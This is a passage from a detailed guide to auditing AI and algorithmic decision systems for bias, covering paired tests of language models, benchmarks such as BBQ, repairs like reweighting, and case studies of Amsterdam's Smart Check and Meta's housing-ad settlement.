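The researchers took 200 anonymised profiles from the matrimonial website Shaadi.com and made 25 versions of each, combining five castes with five income levels. They tested GPT-5-nano, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4, a small Qwen model and BharatGPT, which was built for Indian languages. Each model rated the profiles from 1 to 10 for social acceptance, cultural compatibility and marital stability, from the viewpoint of a bride or groom of a stated caste.

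The models rated matches within a caste highest, up to about 30 percent higher on average than matches between castes. Ratings fell as the distance between castes grew, and were lower still for Dalits, who are at the bottom of the traditional hierarchy. For a Dalit groom, the GPT model gave Shudra women, one step up, an average rating of 5.65 and Brahmin women, at the top, 4.63. Caste affected Gemini's ratings the most and Qwen's very little. BharatGPT, a model built for India, also gave Dalits lower ratings.

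These results are harder to interpret because the prompt described the bride or groom as someone who "comes from a traditional family". A model that accurately predicted such a family's views would also give lower ratings to other castes. An auditor could remove that phrase and the bride's or groom's caste from the prompt to see how much of the gap remains. Even if the model was only predicting the family's views, a matchmaking service that used a prompt like this would pass the prejudice on to its customers as advice.

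There is less evidence about caste bias in hiring. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) cites one study in which models shortlisted candidates with dominant-caste names more often, and another that changed the names in Indian interview transcripts and found no significant effect.

### Questions that probe stereotypes

A paired test needs documents for a particular task. To test a model more generally, developers use fixed sets of questions, such as the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ). A typical question might describe a 25-year-old and an 80-year-old who both took a computer test, and ask who struggled with it. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A second version adds that the younger person struggled, to check whether the model follows the evidence or the stereotype.

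Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions that lack the necessary information. It says "can't tell" 950 times, picks the stereotyped person 40 times and picks the other person 10 times. Its accuracy is 95 percent. BBQ also measures which way the errors lean, on a scale where 0 is balanced and 1 means that every error follows the stereotype:

- lean of the errors: 2 × (40 ÷ 50) − 1 = 0.6
- bias score: 0.6 × the error rate of 0.05 = 0.03

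Four out of five errors follow the stereotype, but the score is only 0.03 because errors are rare. An auditor should ask for both the score and the share of errors that follow the stereotype.

These question sets are cheap and make it easy to compare models. But the questions are public, so a model may have been trained on them. A good score also doesn't guarantee fair decisions. Keita and colleagues cite research in which models passed direct tests of bias but still relied on stereotypes when comparing two candidates.

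### Grading free text

Summaries and letters have to be graded before an auditor can compare them. The auditor can generate a letter for each version of a résumé, remove names and pronouns from the letters, and have two people grade them for warmth, detail and respect. Human graders are slow and expensive, so developers often use another model to grade.

OpenAI tests "first-person fairness" by looking for stereotypes about the user in a model's replies. In each conversation, the user gives a name that is more common among men or among women, such as Brian or Ashley, and then makes a request, such as asking for a fairy tale. An older model, GPT-4o, grades the differences between the replies for harmful stereotypes. OpenAI says GPT-4o's grades were consistent with those of human graders.

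A grading model can be biased or mistaken. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) introduced an automated test of whether models treat opposing political views with equal depth and quality. Anthropic used its own model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, as the grader. According to Fortune (2025), that model scored 94 percent for even-handedness, compared with 97 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Llama 4.

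Anthropic then had GPT-5 grade the replies to 250 of the prompts. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two graders disagreed most about Llama 4, the model with the lowest score. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of replies as even-handed even when one reply, though polite and neutral, did not do what the user had asked. The two graders applied different standards of even-handedness, so a model's score depended partly on which grader was used.

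An auditor can check a grading model the same way as dataset labels, by having people grade a few hundred of the same replies and comparing how often they disagree with the model for each group. If the rates differ between groups, the auditor should correct the instructions or use human graders.

### Crowd audits

Auditors test only for the failures they think of. In a crowd audit, people who use a system or are affected by it try it on their own tasks and report replies that seem unfair. The hiring company could invite 50 people, including disabled applicants and people who write English as a second language, to use its careers chatbot for a week. Their reports would show what kinds of failure occur but not how often, because people report the striking ones. The auditor can then turn each credible report into a paired test.

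Searching for failures also makes ordinary p-values unreliable. An auditor who keeps adding cases and stops as soon as p falls below 0.05 will eventually find statistically significant bias in a fair model. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) instead treats the search as a series of bets.

Suppose the standard is that at least 90 percent of replies are acceptable in every sizeable group of users, and the auditor suspects that the true figure for some group is 70 percent. The auditor starts with an imaginary stake of 1:

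- each unacceptable reply multiplies the stake by 0.30 ÷ 0.10 = 3
- each acceptable reply multiplies it by 0.70 ÷ 0.90 = 0.78

If the model meets the standard, the stake has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20, no matter when the auditor stops. Four unacceptable replies and five acceptable ones would raise the stake to about 23, so nine cases would be enough to conclude that the model fails. The auditor can use earlier results to choose which group to test next, but must draw cases from that group at random. Zhou and colleagues add that a model can pass a targeted search and still be unfair to some groups, because the auditor may have searched badly.

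A crowd can also help decide which problems to investigate first. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (Alexander, Li and colleagues, November 2026) began with a US survey of how people spend their time. GPT-5.4 wrote scenarios about everyday choices, then played 20 characters from each racial, gender or political group, choosing between two actions for each character.

The researchers collected 506 scenarios in which the groups' choices differed significantly. In one, only 25 percent of the "very conservative" characters filled in the census online, while every character in the other political groups did. Non-binary characters tended to choose the more private option. In nearly half of the scenarios, all 20 characters in at least one group made the same choice, so the model was treating the group's members as if they were all alike.

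The number 506 doesn't show how common such bias is, because the researchers searched for it, discarded scenarios with small differences and tried again up to three times. They covered 804 combinations of an activity and a trait, and chance alone could have produced about 40 significant differences on the first attempt. When they ran 306 of the scenarios on Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Max, the groups came out in the same order in 93 and 94 percent of cases. That makes chance a less likely explanation, but the researchers reused the same characters, so if one group happened to contain more shy people, all three models would have reproduced the difference.

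Next, 500 American adults made 8,010 comparisons between pairs of scenarios, choosing which one more urgently needed a review. They prioritized decisions with high stakes and groups whose characters all made the same choice. The size of the gap affected their choices only for political groups. On repeated pairs, people agreed with each other 52.9 percent of the time, barely above the 50 percent expected by chance. Some accepted biases that matched their own stereotypes, and one wrote that "Men are normally more handsoff" with children. A company that uses a crowd to set priorities should therefore recruit people from the groups concerned and record minority objections.

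### Agents that act over several steps

In that study, each character made one hypothetical choice. An agent, by contrast, is a model that carries out a task through a series of actions. A recruiting agent might search for candidates, open some of their profiles, ask a few for more information and write a shortlist. To test it, the auditor adds matched candidates to the pool and logs how the agent treats them at each step.

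Small gaps can add up over several steps. If men have a 98 percent chance of getting through each of five steps and women have a 95 percent chance, the impact ratio is 0.97 at each step. Over all five, 90 percent of men and 77 percent of women get through, a ratio of 0.86.

Whole tasks take time to run, so auditors repeat them less often and have to be careful about random variation. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, warn against measuring that variation with two identical runs and then comparing it with the gap between the highest and lowest of six groups. The gap between the highest and lowest of six random results is on average about 2.25 times the gap between two. If two identical runs differ by 4 points on average, an unbiased model will show an average gap of about 9 points between the highest and lowest of six groups. The auditor should compare the six groups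 with six identical runs.

*AgentFairBench* tests agents in hiring, lending and triage, under four conditions that give them increasing freedom to act. It changes only the names, which signal race and sex. Across 7,909 decisions by four models, its two statistical methods sometimes gave conflicting results. In four of the hiring tests, one method detected an effect of names, although the gap between groups was no larger than random variation would explain. Morla and colleagues offer the benchmark as a tool and do not claim a general finding about agents.

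### What can distort a test

**Unrealistic prompts.** A model may behave more carefully with a short test prompt than with a recruiter's real instructions. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Karvonen and Marks in which simple instructions to avoid bias stopped working once the prompt included realistic details about the job. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates. The auditor should use the company's actual prompt, including any text about the company and its culture.

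**Names that signal class.** A name can suggest a person's education, income and citizenship as well as race, so a model that marks down a name may be reacting to class. This matters if the auditor wants to explain the gap, but it matters less for a disparate impact claim, since real applicants with such names would lose out either way. Some versions of an application may not signal a group at all. When Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify the applicant's group, the models identified the Black versions correctly nearly every time and the white versions only 8 percent of the time. Most of the other answers were "cannot tell".

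**Wording and order.** Small changes to a prompt can change the answers, so the auditor should repeat the test with several wordings. Vohra and Ravikiran found that being first in a list helped a candidate about as much as any demographic difference they measured. Shuffling the order for each request deals with this. They also nearly reported that new wording reversed the racial gap, before noticing that the Black and white names had been on different applications.

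**Recognisable tests.** When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to rank four copies of one application under different names, the models ranked them equally every time. When the models were shown the request again and asked its purpose, they described it as a test of fairness or bias 89 percent of the time. But they also gave equal ranks every time the copies differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties may only reflect that the applications were otherwise identical. Either way, such a test reveals little about how a model ranks real applicants, who are never identical. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore mixed applications of different quality and rotated the names among them over many requests. Only 2 percent of the models' answers then described the request as a fairness test.

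A test may find no bias because it is too weak to detect it. To check for this, Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial gaps to some of the results. Their method measured a gap of 0.50 as 0.48, but could not reliably distinguish a gap of 0.10 from zero.

### What developers report

Developers publish some bias test results in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's tests and safeguards. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 includes the first-person fairness test, which uses more than 600 prompts. The test compares only male and female names, so it doesn't cover race, age or disability. OpenAI chose prompts that it considers ten times as hard as ordinary use, and divides the result by ten to estimate how often bias occurs in practice. If 5 percent of the test conversations had a harmful difference, OpenAI would report 0.5 percent, which is accurate only if the factor of ten is right.

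*GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for OpenAI's next major model, gives bias less prominence. It opens with the seven most important things to know about the launch's safety, which include cybersecurity, monitoring and resistance to misuse, but not bias between groups.

Anthropic's June 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports bias and integrity results similar to those of earlier models. Another Anthropic card has separate sections on political even-handedness and the bias benchmark BBQ.

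A buyer can use these cards to see which traits a developer tested and whether the results got worse from one model to the next. The cards don't show how a model will treat the hiring company's applicants, because the developer used different prompts and documents. To find that out, the company needs to run its own paired tests for each task that affects applicants, including the salary suggestions, and repeat them when the vendor changes the model.

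## Fixing what the audit finds

Suppose the audit finds that the hiring company's résumé screener advances 50 percent of men and 36 percent of women, an impact ratio of 0.72. Several faults could produce that ratio, and a repair that fixes the wrong one may do nothing or may move the problem to another group.

### Finding the cause

| Possible cause | How to check | First repair to try |
|---|---|---|
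| Label: past recruiters undervalued women | Experts regrade old applications without seeing the original decisions | Better labels |
| Sample: the model saw few successful women | Accuracy for women rises as the vendor adds their records | More data, or reweighting |
| Feature: the model penalises gaps in employment | The ratio rises when the vendor retrains without that feature | Remove or replace the feature |
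| Threshold: many women score just below the cut-off | The ratio changes sharply at nearby cut-offs | Move the cut-off for everyone |
| People: recruiters pass over women whom the model advanced | The gap appears or widens after the model's stage | Change how recruiters work |

Several causes can be present at once, so the vendor should change one thing at a time and measure again after each change. The hiring company can fix only the last two causes without the vendor.

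Some disparities come from features that the job requires. Ferrara proposes a test for rankings that removes whatever the job-related features explain, both from the ranking and from the protected trait, and then checks whether the remainders are still associated. A remaining association would mean, for example, that women rank lower than men with the same relevant qualifications. But the result depends on which features the auditor counts as job-related. An auditor who accepts "years without a gap" as a qualification will miss the disparity that needs fixing.

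### Repairs and their costs

Relabelling is the right repair when the model was trained to predict the wrong thing, as with the health-care algorithm that used cost as a measure of illness. But it is slow, since regrading 3,000 applications at ten minutes each would take an expert 500 hours. The experts may also share the recruiters' prejudices.

Reweighting keeps the old labels but makes some records count for more in training. Suppose a file shows that recruiters invited 300 of 600 men and 100 of 400 women. They invited 40 percent of all applicants, so if sex and outcome were unrelated, they would have invited 160 women. The developer therefore counts each invited woman as 160 ÷ 100 = 1.6 people. The same calculation gives a weight of 0.8 for each rejected woman, 0.8 for each invited man and 1.2 for each rejected man. In the weighted file, the invitation rate is 40 percent for both sexes.

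The method treats the whole gap in the records as bias, so the model loses accuracy if part of the gap reflects a real difference. It also gives a few people a lot of weight when successes are rare. If recruiters had invited only five women, each of them would count as about 24 people.

Removing a feature is cheap, but the others may carry the same information. Another option is to train under a fairness constraint. Ordinary training minimises prediction error, and the developer can have it minimise "error + λ × gap" instead, where λ sets how much the gap matters. The results might look like this:

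| λ | Accuracy | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.0% | 0.72 |
| 1 | 80.5% | 0.84 |
| 5 | 77.0% | 0.97 |

The first improvement requires a small trade-off here, while the second requires a large one. Someone at the company has to choose the row, because the choice can't be made by mathematics alone.

Lowering the cut-off for everyone requires no retraining. If the screener then advances 600 of 1,000 men instead of 500, and 480 of 1,000 women instead of 360, the ratio of women's selection rate to men's rises from 0.72 to 0.80. But recruiters have 26 percent more résumés to read, and the model still ranks women as low as before.

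When the gap comes from the recruiters, the company can hide applicants' names from them, give them written criteria, or have two people read each application. These changes take staff time, but retraining the model would not be a substitute for them.

The company should withdraw the model and switch to the fallback named in the audit's scope if no repair works or if nobody can explain a serious gap.

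### Choosing between two models

Suppose the vendor trains 20 versions of the screener with different features and settings, tests each on 1,000 past applicants whom experts have judged suitable or unsuitable, and offers the version with the best impact ratio.

| | Current model | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Men advanced | 250 of 500 | 250 of 500 |
| Women advanced | 180 of 500 | 215 of 500 |
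| Impact ratio | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Accuracy | 81.0% | 80.6% |

The alternative makes only four more mistakes per 1,000 applicants, but its ratio of 0.86 is uncertain and probably too high. With a sample this size, the true value could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.75 to 0.98, and the vendor picked this version because it scored highest of the 20. If all 20 versions had a true ratio of 0.75 and their errors were independent, the highest score would still be about 0.86 on average. The real exaggeration is smaller because the versions were tested on the same applicants, so their errors are partly shared.

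The vendor should therefore test both models on applicants whose data was not used to choose between them. Suppose that each model advances 1,000 of 2,000 new men, while the current model advances 730 of 2,000 new women and the alternative advances 820. The ratios are 0.73 and 0.82. Much of the gain remains, and with 18,000 female applicants a year, about 810 more women would reach a recruiter annually. But if the company's scope requires a ratio of 0.85, the alternative fails, and the company has to keep looking or justify the shortfall.

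Fresh data give a reliable check only the first time they are used. If the vendor keeps adjusting the model and retesting it on the same 4,000 people until it passes, the result may again be partly due to luck.

### How far to search for a less discriminatory alternative

Under disparate impact law, whether a better alternative exists can decide a case, so the parties need to agree on what counts as one. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) strictly defines it as an alternative that is at least as accurate for each group and at least as fair, and better on one of these counts. The vendor's alternative would not qualify, because it is 0.4 points less accurate. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) describes the legal standard more loosely, as an alternative that the employer could find without undue hardship and that serves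 the same goal with less disparate impact. A judge might well accept the vendor's alternative under that definition.

In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) conclude that no purely quantitative definition of such an algorithm is adequate and that the law has to rely on what is reasonable. They also identify mathematical and computational limits on how efficiently a company can search for one, but consider these limits weak, so difficulty is a poor excuse for not searching at all.

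A company might still object that a search could go on forever, since the next model may always be fairer. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) treats this as a problem of when to stop. The company must itself decide how much a given reduction in disparity is worth, and it keeps training models as long as the likely reduction justifies the cost of another round. If the first 20 versions raised the best confirmed ratio from 0.73 to 0.82 and the next 20 only to 0.825, the company has a reason to stop and can show a court the figures.

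A rejected applicant who sues has a harder task, because the employer has the model and the data. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* proposes that the applicant's expert train small models, use them to estimate the tradeoff between accuracy and fairness, and extrapolate to the employer's larger model. This estimate can support a request for the employer's records, but a working alternative model would be more persuasive.

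*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues for such a duty but concedes that the best way to reduce a disparity may often be to use something other than an algorithm. For the hiring company, that might be a short work sample.

### Smart Check in Amsterdam

Amsterdam tested a model, corrected the bias it found, tested the model again on live cases and then abandoned it. The model, Smart Check, was meant to select welfare applications for closer investigation. Investigators could demand bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and reject a higher share of them. Its staff had been flagging about 7 percent of welfare recipients.

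Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reconstructs the Smart Check project from the city's code, documents and test results. Smart Check used 15 features, none of them explicitly a protected trait, and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. It learned from past investigations, which had problems with both the sample and the label from the start. More than half of those cases were labeled "investigation-worthy", a far higher share than among ordinary applicants, and the city admitted that the label was open to subjective interpretation.

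The city chose to equalise the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged, so that the burden of needless investigations would fall evenly. Other measures were available, and they did not all point the same way:

| First model | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of the whole group | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% |
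| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared about 30 percent worse on the city's measure, but flags on Dutch applicants were more often wrong. The figures imply that about 47 percent of the Dutch applicants in these data and 60 percent of the non-Dutch applicants counted as investigation-worthy. The two measures were bound to conflict because these base rates were so far apart.

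The city ran the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts check the flagged ones, without consequences for the applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one. The staff's own process was biased too, but mainly against women, and it seemed to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants less often than Dutch ones.

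The city then reweighted the training data by nationality. Among cases worth investigating, it gave more weight to Western nationals and less to non-Western ones, and it did the reverse among the other cases. On the old applications, this nearly equalised the share of wrong flags. But it also widened the gap in how often a flag was wrong and put full-time parents at a greater disadvantage. In its public algorithm register, the City of Amsterdam said the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and was better than staff at picking cases.

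From June to August 2023, the city used the corrected model on all incoming applications, now with real consequences. Women were 22 percent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were wrongly flagged more often than non-Dutch applicants. Investigations mostly increased, and they found problems at about the same rate as before. The city announced in late November 2023 that it was shelving the project.

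Lighthouse Reports found that the cut-off was probably too low, which is unsurprising for a model trained on data where more than half the cases were positive. Raising it would have been easy. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, though some of it may be chance, since three months of applications is a small test. If the model had wrongly flagged 80 of 800 men and 98 of 800 women, for example, it would also have wrongly flagged women 22 percent more often, but z would be only 1.4. Because the model had completely replaced the staff, the city couldn't tell whether they would have done better on the same applications. Sending a random third of applications through the old process would have provided the comparison.

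The numbers are somewhat uncertain. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so it ran Lighthouse Reports' tests itself, and it could not fully reproduce its earlier results. The differences don't change the overall conclusion. Without the pilot, Amsterdam would have gone ahead based on the old applications, where the repair had worked.

### Whether a repair can itself discriminate

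Amsterdam's correction used people's nationality to change how the model treated them. In the United States, an employer that used race or sex this way could face a disparate treatment claim from the applicants it disadvantaged. The seriousness of the risk depends on where in the process the trait is used.

| Repair | Where race or sex enters | Risk under Title VII |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping a feature that doesn't predict performance | Only in the test that drew attention to the feature | Low |
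| Picking the model with the smaller gap | In the choice between finished models | Disputed |
| Reweighting, or training under a fairness constraint | In training, but not when the model scores an applicant | Disputed, and greater |
| Different cut-offs or adjusted scores for different groups | In the decision about each applicant | Unlawful |

In 1991, Congress banned employers from adjusting scores or using different cut-offs on employment tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. A résumé score would probably count as such a test.

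The main argument is about the second row. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* defends choosing a model by its effect on racial groups. When the Supreme Court struck down affirmative action in college admissions in 2023, it objected to race as a "determinative tip" for individual applicants, but a developer who compares two models does not decide about any individual based on race. *Ricci* also offers some support, because the Court accepted that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it to give everyone a fair chance.

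Opponents reply that the motive is what matters. Suppose the company has room for 430 interviews, which the current model would give to 250 men and 180 women. The alternative, with a ratio of 0.86, would give them to about 231 men and 199 women. At least 19 men would lose an interview, and the company would have chosen the model that rejected them because it wanted more women to pass. The Office of Legal Counsel expressed concern about this kind of pressure on employers in its June 2026 opinion.

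The defenders have the better argument when the company chooses its model before anyone has applied, since no man has yet earned an interview under the old one. Their argument is weaker if the company reruns the selection because it dislikes the results, which is close to what New Haven did. It is also weaker on the third row, where *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* itself accepts that training a model to equalise selection rates may raise legal concerns.

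*Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* points out that computer scientists often reduce the question of discrimination to whether the model uses a protected variable. That test misses deliberate proxies, and it would wrongly flag an auditor who uses the "sex" column only to count outcomes and treats nobody differently.

The hiring company is safest if it can give a reason for the repair that has nothing to do with sex, such as evidence that gaps in employment don't predict performance. The reason has to be true, because a court can read the company's emails. For disability, by contrast, US law requires employers to make reasonable accommodations, so they may have to give a disabled applicant extra time or another format. In the EU, separate cut-offs for men and women would generally be direct discrimination, with only narrow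 room for positive action.

### The Meta housing settlement

In June 2022 the US Justice Department sued Meta over housing advertisements on Facebook. It alleged that Meta's algorithms relied partly on protected traits and showed the ads to a different mix of people than the advertiser had asked for. Meta denied wrongdoing and settled. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) set a civil penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum. It also required Meta to stop offering housing advertisers a tool that found users similar to an existing audience, and to build a Variance Reduction System.

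The system compares the people who could have seen an ad with the people who did. If the eligible audience is half men and half women, but 40 percent of an ad's showings go to men and 60 percent to women, the variance is half the sum of the two differences:

½ × (10% + 10%) = 10%

The system then raises or lowers Meta's bids for particular users to bring the two audiences closer together. It takes sex from users' profiles and estimates race from surname and postcode.

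Meta and the department agreed on targets in January 2023. They also chose a consulting firm, Guidehouse, to check every four months whether Meta met them. Meta paid the firm. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) gives these results for ads with more than 1,000 showings, from May to August 2024:

| Variance limit | Share of ads that had to meet it | Share that did |
|---|---|---|
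| Sex, 10% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Guidehouse's calculations matched Meta's exactly. But the firm worked from totals that Meta supplied for each ad and tested the underlying method only on artificial data, so it could confirm Meta's arithmetic more easily than the accuracy of the figures behind it.

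In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) independently tested the system by buying 36 pairs of identical ads and declaring one ad in each pair a housing ad, which switched the system on. Without the system, the racial variance was above 10 percent in all 18 pairs that measured race. With it, the variance was below 10 percent in all 18 and below 5 percent in 15. Their baseline tends to make the system look more effective than it is, because they had to estimate the eligible audience from ads that the system had already adjusted.

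They also found that ads with the system on reached 9.82 percent fewer people on average, and that reaching 1,000 people cost advertisers 12.02 percent more. In four of six tests with an ad for a hair product, fewer people in both compared groups saw the ad. Lawyers call this levelling down, meaning that the gap closes because the better-off group loses while nobody gains.

The targets allowed this, and they had other gaps:

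- They counted showings instead of people. Showing an ad once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly equal.
- They counted ads instead of audiences. For race, 19 percent of ads could miss the 10 percent limit. In a sample of political ads, the largest 19 percent had 78.9 percent of all showings, so Meta could in theory have met the target while leaving most of what people see unchanged. Imana and colleagues do not report that it did.
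- They covered only sex and race. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, criticises the omission of traits such as disability and national origin, and of combinations of traits.

In October 2023 Meta extended the system to job and credit ads in the United States, according to the company's announcement, *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023). No court-backed targets applied to those ads. When Imana and colleagues declared the hair-product ad as a job or credit ad, 55 to 60 percent of its audience was Black, compared with 43 to 44 percent when they declared it as housing and 60 to 65 percent with the system off. They showed only one kind of ad to three audiences, but the results suggest that the system corrected much less where nobody was checking.

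The system also illustrates the legal dispute over repairs. The part that adjusts the bids doesn't receive a user's race or sex, but *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) observes that, if the system works, the effect is the same as if that part received them.

Imana and colleagues split an ad's budget between groups, which reached more people in every group at a lower cost than Meta's system. Platforms don't let ordinary US advertisers target housing, job or credit ads by demographic group, so Meta would have to do the splitting. Corpus and Koenecke (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, tried a version on Google with a state agency whose ads for small-business support had reached too many men. They gave part of the budget to users whose sex Google had not inferred, to avoid excluding them. This reduced the skew and cost less than splitting the budget only between men and women.

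Court oversight of Meta was due to end on 27 June 2026, four years after the settlement took effect. The Justice Department's case page dates from January 2025, and the last Guidehouse report on it is the fifth, revised in December 2024. In 2026, Corpus and Koenecke still described the system as handling housing, job and credit ads. Once the agreement expires, Meta no longer has to meet the settlement's targets but must still comply with the Fair Housing Act.

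### Removing data, and models trained on it

Some findings require deleting data rather than making the model fairer. For example, the vendor may have trained the model on applications it had no right to use, or on pirated books. Deleting a record from the training file, its backups and any derived files is tedious but straightforward. However, the model still contains whatever it learned from the record.

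The surest remedy is to retrain the model from scratch without the material the audit flagged. This may take hours for a résumé screener, but it can cost many millions of dollars for a large language model, so researchers have looked for cheaper methods, known as machine unlearning.

In *Machine Unlearning* (2021), Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed dividing the data before training. The vendor could split its 60,000 applications into 20 parts of 3,000, train a small model on each and combine their votes. If one applicant asks for deletion, the vendor retrains only one of the 20 models. The benefit shrinks quickly as requests accumulate, because 50 randomly scattered requests would affect 18 or 19 of the 20 parts. Each small model also learns from less data, which can reduce accuracy.

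Other methods adjust a finished model until it no longer reproduces the unwanted material. They take little computing, but they may only hide the material. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested methods designed to preserve a language model's general abilities. The treated models retained on average 21 percent of the knowledge they were supposed to forget, and 83 percent after they were compressed to save memory, a routine step. If a vendor says it has "unlearned" something, a buyer should ask whether anyone has tried to recover it, including after compression and further training.

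Unlearning is also the wrong tool for most gaps between groups. A preference for men comes from a pattern across thousands of records, so removing a few won't change it.

Regulators can order a company to delete a model as well as the data. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) did so in 2021 with Everalbum, a photo app that had used customers' pictures to develop face recognition. The FTC's 2023 case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid involved bias. Rite Aid's face recognition system for spotting suspected shoplifters was more likely to raise false alarms in stores in mostly Black and Asian neighbourhoods. The order banned the company for five years from using the technology for security, and required it to delete the images and the algorithms built from them. Private settlements may require less. Anthropic, for example, agreed to destroy its pirated book files, but not its models.

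Copies that other people have already downloaded, such as those of LAION's old list of images, are mostly beyond recall. In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (2021), Kenneth Peng and colleagues found that researchers went on using face datasets after their creators had withdrawn them, often through copies and modified versions. A dataset's owner can still do several things:

- Tell every known recipient what to delete, and ask for written confirmation. The GDPR generally requires a company that erases someone's data to notify those it gave the data to, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort.
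- Publish a corrected version under a new number, with a notice on the old page that says why it changed.
- Require registration for future downloads, so that the next recall has a mailing list.
- Avoid publishing a list of the removed items if it would help people find them.

The Rite Aid order required the company to direct third parties to delete the material too. The hiring company can get a similar power through a contract clause that requires the vendor to pass deletion requests on to anyone who received the data.

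### Closing a finding

A finding can stay open for years if it belongs to nobody. For the ratio of 0.72, the hiring company's record might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Cause | The model penalises gaps in employment, which do not predict performance |
| Owner | The head of recruitment, who can suspend the screener |
| Until the repair | Recruiters read every application that the model rejects for a job with fewer than 50 applicants, and the cut-off is lower for the rest |
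| Deadline | 60 days, after which the company switches to its fallback |
| Retest | On new applicants, by someone who did not make the repair |
| Redress | Reassess everyone the old model rejected in the past year |

The Meta settlement has a useful rule for missed deadlines. If Meta didn't meet a target on time, it had to explain the likely cause and what it would do about it. After two failures in a row, the parties could begin a formal dispute and eventually go back to court.

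The retest should repeat the measure that revealed the problem. It should also cover the groups that passed the first time, since Amsterdam's correction made things worse for parents. If the company decides to accept a gap, it should not mark the finding as fixed.

Repairing a model helps future applicants but not those the old model turned away. In *Louis v. SafeRent*, tenants who paid with housing vouchers sued a company whose scores landlords used to screen applicants. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) records that the 2024 settlement addressed both past and future applicants, with a payment of $2.275 million and a change to the algorithm. The paper also counts the Meta case as one in which claimants achieved redress, but Meta paid its penalty to the government. Meta's settlement gave nothing to people who had missed a housing ad, and identifying them would have been hard.

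In a year, the old model rejected 11,520 of the 18,000 women who applied and 9,000 of the 18,000 men. The hiring company knows who they are, so it can run all 20,520 applications through the repaired screener and invite those who now pass to be considered for current openings. Reassessing only the women would expose it to a claim from the men. Many of the original jobs will be gone, so the company should ask its lawyer whether it owes some applicants compensation. It should also decide quickly what to tell the rejected applicants, because an applicant usually has only 180 or 300 days, depending on the state, to file a charge with the EEOC.

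## Deciding how often to audit

A retest can show that a repair worked for the applicants tested. But next year's applicants may be different, the vendor may update the model, and the recruiters may move the cut-off. An audit result becomes less reliable over time, and nobody knows in advance how quickly.

### Fixed dates, triggers and monitoring

An organisation can audit on fixed dates, audit when something changes, or monitor outcomes continuously.

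Audits on fixed dates are easy to budget for, and people are likely to notice if one is skipped. Yearly reports that use the same measures are easy to compare. But a model could change a week after its audit and then run for almost a year before anyone checks it.

A trigger is an event that calls for an early check. The usual ones are:

- A new model version. The company runs the new version on recent applications and compares the groups before it goes live.
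- New data. If the vendor retrains the model on different applications, the auditor repeats the checks on the dataset too.
- A new use or population. A screener that worked for experienced staff may fail on apprentices, who are much younger.
- A change of vendor. The old audit is useful only for comparison.
- A complaint. One credible complaint justifies looking at the records, and several with the same apparent cause justify a full audit.
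- A change of law. This may require new criteria but no new measurements.

An event can trigger an audit only if somebody notices it, and outcomes can change without any obvious event. At Barcelona Activa, the gender gap in shortlisting narrowed over five years, although Galdón-Clavell found no record of retraining or deliberate intervention.

Continuous monitoring can catch such changes, but only in outcomes that the organisation logs. A count of who gets an interview won't show that the training labels are unsound or that the vendor had no right to the data. For a system that affects people's jobs or loans, it is safest to monitor selection rates, audit early after a trigger, and also carry out a full audit on a fixed date in case the first two missed something.

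### Intervals in current rules

The law sometimes sets a minimum. This table gives the position in December 2026.

| Rule | Interval | Status |
|---|---|---|
| New York City, bias audits of hiring tools | No use of a tool if its last audit is more than a year old | In force |
| California, privacy risk assessments | Before the use starts, a review at least every three years, and an update within 45 days of a material change | In force, but existing uses have until 31 December 2027 |
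| EU AI Act, risk management (Article 9) | Continuous, with regular reviews | Not yet in force |
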